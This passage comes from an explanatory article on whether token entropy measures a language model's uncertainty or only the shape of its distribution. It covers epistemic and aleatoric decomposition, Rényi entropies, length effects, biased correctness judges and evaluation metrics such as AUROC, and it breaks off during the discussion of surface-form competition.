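# Does Entropy Measure a Language Model's Uncertainty or the Shape of Its Distribution?

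## What entropy measures and what counts as uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A large language model computes a probability distribution for every word it produces, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate their entropy. Researchers commonly treat this entropy as a measure of how unsure the model is. If a model's answer about a drug dose had high entropy, that would be a reason to check the dose elsewhere.

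This reading treats the shape of a distribution as evidence of a model's knowledge. This often works, but entropy sometimes rises or falls for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. Knowing where the probabilities come from helps explain how this can happen.

### From logits to a sampled answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the computation that most current models share. An embedding step turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers,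 positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher temperatures make the distribution more even.

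The next step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Either way, the chosen token is added to the input and the computation runs again for the next position. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

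### The formula, and a 50/50 split

For a distribution that gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If $n$ outcomes are equally probable, the formula reduces to $\ln n$, which is 0.69 nats for two outcomes, 1.39 for four and about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) gives two standard interpretations of entropy, as the degree of uniformity of a distribution and as the amount of information gained by observing the outcome, and neither concerns whether the outcome is true.

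Now take a model that puts half its probability on each of two outputs, and consider three questions that might bring this about.

A language model can split evenly between two answers for different reasons. Asked for the capital of France, it might split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who give this pair in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that such a model is not uncertain in any sense that matters. Asked for a prime number between 12 and 18, a model might split between 13 and 17, which are both correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". It means "head", and a model that splits evenly on this question lacks a fact that any Swahili dictionary would supply.

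The entropy is 0.69 nats in all three cases because the formula uses only the probabilities of the two outputs, which are one half each. Entropy does not depend on what the outputs mean or how they relate to each other or to the world.

Entropy does not depend on which outcome has which probability. Suppose one model gives "head" a probability of 0.9 and "tail" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. If the correct answer is "head", the first model is right and the second is confidently wrong, but both have an entropy of 0.33 nats. Confident errors are common in machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, show an image classifier that mislabelled a photograph as "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63 per cent. If a model's low-entropy answers tend to be true, that is a result of its training, and it may hold for one set of questions but not for another.

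Temperature is the clearest example of how entropy can change while the model's weights, logits and most likely token stay the same. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, and all others have negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.58 nats. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy falls to 0.37 nats.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

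Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as in the Swahili question, and more data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the thing predicted, so it remains even for a perfect model. The usual example is a fair coin. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that no model can predict the next toss, however complex the model or large its training set. The uncertainty in the prime-number question is also aleatoric, even though nothing about 13 and 17 is random, because a perfect model still could not tell which of them the next person to answer will write down.

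A single probability is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and another time may give 20 per cent as a best guess from hardly any data. The entropy is 0.69 nats for the well-founded forecast and 0.50 for the poorly founded one, which is the wrong order for someone who wants to find out where the forecaster lacks knowledge.

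The Bayesian remedy is to stop treating the model as fixed. Many different settings of the parameters, that is, of the numbers that training adjusts, would fit the training data about equally well. Write $\theta$ for one such setting, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output. Then the entropy of the prediction averaged over all plausible settings splits into two terms:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

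The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy given the parameters, which is the average entropy of the individual models and is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the output and the parameters. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe it as disagreement between the models and use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. To estimate it, one trains an ensemble of models, computes the entropy of their averaged predictions, and subtracts the average of their individual entropies. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this method as standard for choosing training data and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

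Three imaginary ensembles, all with a 50/50 average, show the arithmetic (in nats):

| Predictions of the individual models | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 100/0, half give 0/100 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Half give 90/10, half give 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Well-trained models asked about a fair coin would produce the top row. Models that had each learned a different guess about "kichwa" would produce the middle row. Both rows have the same total, but they can be distinguished by how that total is split.

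This split does not separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. If every model in the ensemble gives the two sentences about Paris equal probability, the 0.69 nats count as aleatoric. If half the models always write one sentence and half always write the other, the same 0.69 nats count as epistemic. In both cases, every model gives the same answer about the capital of France. The decomposition can be applied to strings or to meanings, and researchers have to choose between them before calculating it.

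### Why one large model does not yield the split

The decomposition needs a distribution over parameters. Malinin and Gales note that exact Bayesian inference is intractable for neural networks, so they used ensembles, which were feasible for the translation and speech-recognition systems they studied. Kuhn and colleagues say that training several independent large language models is often prohibitively expensive. Outsiders also frequently have no access to the weights. Some methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues instead vary a small set of added weights or switch off parts of the network at random. These methods require less compute, but they explore variations on one trained model, and it is uncertain whether those variations disagree wherever the model lacks knowledge.

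The total entropy is also hard to compute for long answers because it is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. That is too many to add up, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample of answers.

Most published entropies therefore come from a single model. With only one setting of $\theta$, there is no disagreement to measure, so the mutual information is zero and the formula counts all the entropy as aleatoric. That is plainly wrong for a model that splits evenly on "kichwa". An entropy from one model mixes both kinds of uncertainty, along with anything that comes from wording.

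### A boundary that moves

The division itself is also open to objection. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who did much to establish it, concede that "reducible" is a blurry word. They describe two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature is measured. No amount of data on that feature will separate the classes, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but measuring a second feature may separate them completely. Liang and colleagues report that Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore define the two kinds of uncertainty only relative to a chosen set of inputs, outputs and candidate models, together with a probability distribution over inputs and outputs.

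The choice of candidate models matters as much as the inputs. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. One school of thought counts the misfit as aleatoric because more data will not remove it. Another replies that a curve would remove it, so the misfit is epistemic. The paper also finds that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that flatly contradict each other, as in the middle row of the table, its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum by the mutual-information definition but close to the minimum by a definition that counts how many models remain plausible.

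Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also fail to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which the two scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked the inputs very similarly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds that popular information-theoretic quantities can be poor estimators of what people use them to measure, though they are still useful for deciding which data to collect.

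The equation still holds because it is an identity of information theory, but the critics undermine the habit of treating its two terms as natural kinds that a program can measure directly. The distinction remains clear enough to use when the question, the admissible answers and the type of model are all fixed. For example, more Swahili text would resolve a language model's uncertainty about "kichwa", but more arithmetic would not make 13 a better answer than 17.

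### Where researchers read entropy

So far the outcomes have been tokens or short answers, but researchers compute entropies at several points in a model's computation. The survey by Liang and colleagues sorts methods by where in that computation they observe uncertainty, which earlier surveys had not done. Starting from the output, the first level is meaning. Semantic entropy is computed there by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. The second level is token probabilities, which have the longest history. The third is the hidden states, and the fourth is the separate contributions that each part of a layer adds to the hidden state, including attention weights.

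Hidden states are vectors, so they have no entropy of this kind until they are converted into a distribution. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final output step to a middle layer. Attention weights already form a distribution because they come out of a softmax, but that distribution is over earlier positions in the text. High attention entropy means that the model is drawing on many positions at once. Interpreting this as uncertainty about the answer requires a further argument, which is not necessary for token entropy.

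The order matters because each step outward discards information. For example, the output step drops the overall length of the hidden-state vector, and grouping by meaning drops the wording. Whether the discarded information would have helped depends on what one wants to predict.

### Testing a score that has no ground truth

Researchers cannot look up how unsure a model really was, so they test an uncertainty score against something they can check, nearly always whether the answer was correct. Out of 159 papers, Liang and colleagues count 146 that test against correctness, 11 that test against whether the answer rests on a supplied document, and 3 that test against whether the question was properly specified.

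Researchers need a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer when its ROUGE-L score, which measures longest-common-subsequence overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. Others require an exact match or have another model judge the answer. Liang and colleagues complain that papers don't state their rule and then compare results obtained under different rules.

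The usual summary figure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Say two wrong answers have entropies of 1.2 and 0.6, and two right ones have 0.9 and 0.3. Of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one has the higher entropy in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. (The sentence in Kuhn and colleagues' paper that defines AUROC has the two answers swapped; their results follow the usual direction.)

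AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change to a model that halved every entropy would not affect it. Calibration is a separate property. It is the agreement between a stated probability and the actual frequency of correct answers. A score that always equals the model's average accuracy has no calibration error, as Liang and colleagues note, but it cannot rank answers because it is the same for all of them.

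They used AUROC to compare the observation points. For three models and three sets of questions, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict correctness from the information at each point, adding the inner points to the outer ones step by step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.871 from meanings alone, 0.884 with token probabilities added, and 0.910 with everything. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it rose only from 0.796 with meanings alone to 0.807 with everything. The sampled meanings therefore already contained much of the information these probes could use. However, the ready-made estimators in the same experiment, including token entropy and semantic entropy, used only part of the signal that the trained probes found.

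Correctness is a usable but imperfect proxy for whether a model is certain. A model that wavers between 13 and 17 when both are correct has high entropy but is always right, which lowers the AUROC. A model that absorbed a false belief from its training data has low entropy but is wrong, which also lowers the AUROC, even though the low entropy may accurately reflect that the model is not unsure. A high AUROC doesn't prove that entropy measures uncertainty either, because entropy and error can both rise with a third factor, such as answer length.

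When entropy changes, it is more informative to ask whether the model's knowledge changed too. Knowledge here means the information in the weights and the input from which the model can produce a right answer. If a model learns the word "kichwa", its entropy on the question about that word falls from 0.69 nats towards zero. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy, but that drop is a distribution-shape artifact, meaning a difference in the score that comes from how probability is spread or counted, with no matching difference in knowledge. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison in which only one of these causes could have changed the entropy.

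## Improbable tokens and answer length

Two distribution-shape artifacts come from counting. Token entropy has a term for every token in the vocabulary, including tens of thousands that the model would almost never pick. The entropy of a whole answer has a term for every token in the answer. Either sum can grow because it has more terms, while the model knows as much as before. (Attention entropy can grow with the length of the context for the same reason.)

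### How improbable tokens raise entropy

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 10,000 others. The most likely token contributes only 0.09 nats to the entropy. Each of the others has a probability of 0.00001, which the formula multiplies by −ln 0.00001, or 11.5, so together they contribute 1.15 nats. The total is 1.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two tokens. Measured by entropy, the model is far more uncertain in the first case, even though it strongly favours one token.

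Whether that ranking is wrong depends partly on how people use the model. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces one of the 10,000 unlikely tokens in one draw out of ten, so the spread affects the output, while greedy decoding never produces any of them.

Rényi entropy is a family of measures that lets the user choose how much small probabilities count:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

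The number $\alpha$ is the order. As it approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary entropy used so far, also called Shannon entropy. Orders above 1 shrink small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones, and orders below 1 enlarge them by a larger factor. At order 2 the sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. In the example, the favourite adds 0.81 to this sum and the 10,000 others together add 0.000001, so the order-2 entropy is 0.21 nats. The even split still has 0.69 nats, so it now has the higher entropy.

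| Order | 0.9 on one token, 0.1 over 10,000 others | Even split between two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts the possible tokens) | 9.21 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 6.97 | 0.69 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| ∞ (uses only the top token) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that Shannon entropy suits language models poorly because the models' vocabularies are very large and have long tails. They prefer order-2 entropy because it is less sensitive to low-probability noise. However, they used it to analyse reinforcement learning and did not test whether it predicts a model's errors better than Shannon entropy does.

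### Cutting off the tail

Many researchers never see the tail because commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. OpenAI returned at most 20 when Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) described the practice in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. These values normally come from the unscaled logits, so the sampling temperature does not change them. In the example, the top 20 tokens contribute 0.10 of the 1.25 nats, so counting only those tokens removes the artifact and most of the entropy.

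How much entropy a cut removes depends on the missing probability and on how many tokens share it. If a total probability $Q$ lies outside the top tokens, the missing entropy is greatest when $N$ remaining tokens share it equally, which gives an upper bound of

$$\Delta H_{\max} = Q \ln \frac{N}{Q}$$

Moslonka and colleagues measured $Q$ on 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. By the tenth token, the median missing probability was below 0.0001. Even if the whole vocabulary of 131,072 tokens shared that remainder, it would add only 0.002 nats. A tail like the one in the example is far from typical for this model, although the median doesn't show how large the tail is at the positions where its distribution is most spread out.

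Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) report in *HALT* that, across 12 models, the top token held 57–65 per cent of the probability, the top 10 held 93–99 per cent and the top 20 held 95–99.7 per cent. They conclude that entropy over 20 tokens closely approximates entropy over the full vocabulary. The bound supports this where the top 20 hold 99.7 per cent, because the remaining 0.3 per cent, spread over 50,000 tokens, could add at most 0.05 nats. Where they hold 95 per cent, the remaining 5 per cent could add up to 0.69 nats, as much as an even split between two tokens. Real tails are not uniform, so the true loss is smaller, but how much smaller can't be determined from the share of probability alone.

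The runners-up to the top token seem to help in detecting errors, but the thousands of tokens in the far tail seem to make little difference. *HALT* is a small neural network that reads the top log-probabilities token by token and predicts whether a response contains a false or unsupported statement. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.593 with one log-probability per token to 0.658 with 10 and 0.670 with 20. The AUROC of Moslonka and colleagues' detector levelled off at about 8 to 10 log-probabilities per token.

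### Which order predicts errors best

The best available test contradicts the example, which makes order 2 look like the better choice. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) compared orders from 1/4 to infinity on mathematics problems. Their decoder develops 32 partial solutions in parallel and steers them towards text to which the model assigns high probability. At each step they computed an entropy from the next-token distributions and combined it across the partial solutions, then added up the results over the whole solution. They checked how well the total predicted a wrong final answer, using four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 problems from each of the benchmarks MATH500 and GSM8K.

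Order 1/2 beat Shannon entropy in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH500 its AUROC ranged from 0.834 to 0.884, against 0.821 to 0.866 for Shannon entropy. One further run, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also tested order 2. Order 1/2 did best, with an AUROC of 0.841, even though it makes the problem in the example much worse. Shannon entropy reached 0.814, and order 2, which fixes the problem, reached 0.810.

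For any order $\alpha$ above 1, the Rényi entropy of a next-token distribution lies between $-\ln p_{\max}$ and $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that value, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token. At order 2, for example, the entropy is at most twice $-\ln p_{\max}$. Entropies of these orders therefore depend little on how the model divides the remaining probability, and that division seems to carry information about errors. Most of the useful information lies in the probabilities of the most likely tokens. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues computed the entropy of order 1/2 from only the 10 most likely tokens, it still predicted errors better than the log-probability of the answer in all seven settings where they recorded it, by 0.008 to 0.041.

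The choice of order made less difference with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where orders 1/2, 1 and 4 all scored between 0.863 and 0.867. The comparison also used only mathematics questions, so it gives no strong reason to change the order for other kinds of question.

At orders below 1/2, improbable tokens again influence the total. As the order approaches zero, each step contributes the logarithm of the vocabulary size whatever the probabilities are, so the total becomes a multiple of the number of tokens. The total already mostly measures length at order 1/4, where its rank correlation with solution length was at least 0.93 and the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 dropped from 0.834 to 0.743.

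### Adding up or averaging

Length enters through the chain rule, which gives the entropy of a whole answer $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ to a question $x$ in terms of token entropies:

$$H(Y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[H(Y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and the expectation averages over everything the model might have written up to that point. For example, a model might choose between two first tokens with equal probability. After one of them the rest of the answer is certain, and after the other there are four equally likely continuations. The entropy of the answer is 0.69 nats for the first token plus half of 1.39 for the continuation, or 1.39 nats in total. Adding up the token entropies along one sampled answer gives either 0.69 or 2.08, depending on the first token, so this sum can be a rough estimate of the true entropy.

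Many researchers divide this sum by the number of tokens and report the mean token entropy, which can reverse the ranking of two answers. An answer of 10 tokens at 0.2 nats each has a sum of 2 nats and a mean of 0.2 nats. An answer of 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each has a sum of 5 nats and a mean of 0.05 nats. The longer answer is therefore more uncertain by the sum but less uncertain by the mean.

The same choice arises for scores based on probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, removes this effect and is the same for both answers.

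Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue against averaging token entropies over an answer. By the chain rule, an answer's uncertainty accumulates over its tokens, and dividing by the length removes that accumulation. Their data allow a clean comparison because the sum and the mean use the same token entropies and differ only in the division. The table gives the AUROC of the sum, the mean and length alone, in that order. The last two columns repeat the comparison using only pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same quarter of the length range.

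| Benchmark and model | Sum | Mean | Length alone | Sum, similar length | Mean, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.825 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.813 | 0.755 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.821 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.789 | 0.747 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.722 | 0.789 | 0.715 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.390 | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.760 | 0.728 | 0.592 | 0.757 | 0.723 |
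| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.479 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.493 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.691 | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.690 |

On MATH500, dividing by the length lowers the score by 0.11 to 0.48. With Llama, the mean does worse than guessing, which means that its wrong solutions tended to have lower mean entropy than its correct ones. The mean also does not track difficulty. From the easiest to the hardest of the five levels in MATH500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 91 to 57 per cent, but its mean token entropy only rose from 0.088 to 0.090. The summed order-4 entropy rose from 12.8 to 32.6.

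The last two columns show that among solutions of similar length, the advantage of the sum on MATH500 shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.07. Much of its advantage there therefore comes from length, which the mean discards and which predicts errors on this benchmark quite well by itself. On GSM8K, where length predicts little, the mean does better than the sum for two of the four models. The sum still measures more than length, since it also separates right from wrong solutions of similar length.

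Using length this way is defensible in mathematics, because a hard problem tends to need a long solution and every step is another chance to go wrong. In a trivia answer, extra words often just restate the question. Dividing by length can therefore remove a real signal in mathematics but an artifact in trivia.

Older results fit this. When Malinin and Gales tested length normalisation in translation and speech recognition, it improved the detection of errors and of unfamiliar inputs, with one exception. They think the exception likely arose because a longer translation has more chances to contain a token that the system fails to copy correctly, and averaging hides that failure. Normalisation may hardly matter for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares one score with and without normalisation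 on five sets of short questions about images, and the AUROCs differ by at most 0.01. It recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become extremely small.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that length bias persists even in scores that have been divided by length. The paper's remedy is to fit a line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. If the line predicts an entropy of 3 nats for 100-token answers, an answer of that length with 5 nats gets a corrected score of 2 nats. The paper reports consistent improvements over normalised scores in translation, summarisation and question answering. In a task like MATH500, though, the correction would also remove any real information that length carries about errors.

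Both the sum and the mean reduce an answer to one number, which discards information about individual tokens. Using the same kind of log-probabilities, Shapiro and colleagues compared classifiers that see only summary statistics of a response with networks that read it token by token. The best summary-statistic classifier had an F1 score of 0.430, and the worst token-by-token network had 0.551. Answer length did not explain *HALT*'s success, since length predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the detector.

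### When the correctness judge is biased by length too

Answer length can distort the labels that researchers use to test an uncertainty score, as well as the score itself. One example is ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Kuhn and colleagues used. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6. The F1 version of ROUGE-L combines the two into 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.3, while "Paris" alone would score 1.

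Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how such mistakes affect AUROC. Let $A$ be the true AUROC of a score and $\hat{A}$ the AUROC measured with an imperfect judge. Let $a$ be the share of answers judged right that are right, and $b$ the share of answers judged wrong that are wrong. Suppose we draw at random one answer judged right and one judged wrong. If both labels are correct, the answer judged wrong has the higher uncertainty with probability $A$. If both labels are mistaken, the answer judged wrong is actually the right one, so the probability is $1-A$. If only one label is mistaken, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so the probability is one half.

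These probabilities hold as long as the judge's mistakes are independent of the uncertainty score, given whether the answer is right. Adding up the cases then gives

$$\hat{A} = ab\,A + (1-a)(1-b)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a+b-1)\big(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Independent mistakes pull every score towards 0.5 by the same factor. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The better method still scores higher if $a + b$ exceeds 1 and there are enough answers.

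This protection disappears when the judge's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. For example, if two right answers have 5 and 20 tokens, two wrong answers have 6 and 19, and the uncertainty score is just the answer's length, the true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge accepts the two short answers and rejects the two long ones, it makes two mistakes, and the measured AUROC is 1.

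If a judge tends to accept answers on which a method is confident, the measured AUROC is higher than it would be if the judge's mistakes were independent of the method's confidence. The opposite tendency makes it lower. Santilli and colleagues make the stronger claim that the first tendency raises the measured AUROC above the true one. Their inequality doesn't quite establish this, because independent mistakes would already lower the measured value, and a weak correlation may not make up the difference. Their practical conclusion still holds, because the size of the distortion varies between methods and can therefore change which one ranks first.

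To see whether this happens in practice, they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness judges. The methods included sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, semantic entropy and trained probes. The judges used word overlap, similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), or another language model. The answers came from four models with about 7 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, so the answers were likely to contain the extra words that overlap measures penalise.

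Changing only the judge changed the ranking of the methods. The change was clearest for two baselines that ignored the model's probabilities and counted the tokens or characters in the answer. They were competitive with real uncertainty methods under word-overlap and embedding judges, but came last under language-model judges. The relative positions of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also shifted substantially. Sequence probability assigns more uncertainty to long answers, so it benefits from a judge that favors short ones. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated its rank in an earlier benchmark.

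The team could not tell from the changing rankings alone which judge to believe, so they had people rate 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four ratings for each. Language-model judges agreed best with the human raters, and their verdicts did not depend on answer length. The F1 version of ROUGE-L favoured short answers and was very sensitive to the threshold. Moslonka and colleagues provide separate support for language-model judges, finding that Gemma-3-12b-it agreed with human annotators on 95.7 per cent of 1,333 answers.

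Santilli and colleagues therefore propose, as their main control, a language-model judge that researchers have first checked against human ratings on the same task. They warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty method, since the two would then share mistakes. The recall version of ROUGE-L takes less compute and ignores the answer's length, but it agrees less well with people and gives higher scores to answers that list several guesses. Length is also only one possible common cause. Rare words, for example, may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer. Reporting the AUROC of length alone, as in this experiment and the one on mathematics, is an easy way to spot the length problem.

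If a judge favours short answers, removing length from an uncertainty score can lower the score's measured AUROC even when the corrected score is better. The judge's bias must therefore be corrected before anyone can tell whether the residual method of Vashurin and colleagues helped.

The mathematics results are less prone to this bias because the graders checked only whether the final answers matched exactly, regardless of the solution's length. Length could still affect the results, because a solution that hit the 2,048-token limit might stop before reaching its answer. Llama hit this limit on 82 of the 500 MATH500 problems. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues removed such cases, their order-1/2 score still beat log-probability in all eight settings.

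### Tests beyond AUROC

Recent work treats AUROC as one test among several. Liang and colleagues sort the measures into seven families. Some are similar to AUROC, such as the easily interpreted accuracy–rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as one discards the most uncertain answers. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues discarded the 20 per cent of MATH500 problems with the highest order-1/2 entropy, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 75.8 per cent on all the problems to 86.0 per cent on the rest. Other families measure different things, such as whether a score supports good yes-or-no decisions or whether a method meets its guaranteed error rate.

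These measures can disagree. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports several of them for Llama-3.2-1B. In one set of results, sequence probability and its length-normalised counterpart, perplexity, had similar AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.641, but their expected calibration errors, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, were 0.27 and 0.51. The length-normalised score ranked answers almost as well, but its error was much larger when it was used as a probability.

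Averages over a whole benchmark can also hide the cases that matter most. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) compares the problem with privacy, where a system that exposes a few people's data has failed even if it protects everyone else. Users tend to trust confident answers, so a confident falsehood does more harm than a hesitant one. The paper suggests computing AUROC separately on the most and the least certain answers, so that many easy questions don't inflate the result. It adds that this would still measure ranking and would not guarantee safety.

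Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's confidence behaves like a probability. They keep AUROC and calibration as tests of usefulness and add two other groups of tests. Tests of structural coherence check whether confidence follows the rules of probability, such as whether the confidences in all the different answers to one question add up to one. Tests of faithfulness check whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of a question or an answer changes, so they directly test for one kind of distribution-shape artifact.

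One coherence test uses two-step questions, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. If the prompt supplies the first answer, only the second step remains. A coherent model should be at least as confident about this easier question as about the full one. Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree in meaning. With the model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, confidence was lower on the easier question in 31 per cent of cases. Yet this method had the best AUROC, the usual standard, of the three they tested, at 0.825.

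Of the other two methods, one asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and the other read the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Their AUROCs were only 0.559 and 0.596. Stated confidence nevertheless broke the two-step rule in just 4.9 per cent of cases, because it was close to 100 per cent almost everywhere and so rarely varied enough to break it. It failed badly on another rule, which requires the confidences in different answers to the same question to sum to one. On average, the sum was off by about five. Passing one coherence test therefore means little without a test of whether the score varies with the question.

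These tests do not require anyone to mark the model's answers as right or wrong, so a judge that prefers short answers cannot bias them as it biases AUROC. However, they are subject to sampling noise. When a model is equally confident about two questions, estimates from 16 answers each will often put them in the wrong order by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that noise does not explain their findings, because one kind of inconsistency grew as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. But that check concerned changes in wording, so some of the 31 per cent may still be noise.

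## One answer in many wordings

A model that is certain what to call the machine on a desk may still split its probability evenly between "computer" and "PC". The entropy is then 0.69 nats, and all of it comes from the choice of word. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. The probabilities of all possible strings must add up to one, so different strings for the same idea compete for probability.

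Holtzman and colleagues studied the problem in multiple-choice tests, which list only one wording of each answer. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model assigns probability to every possible string, so a large share may go to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "puddle", even if most of the probability is on baths of some kind. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it picks "Canada" when the other option is worded "U.S. of A.".

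### Correcting for rare wordings

The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed is to divide out how common each wording is:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

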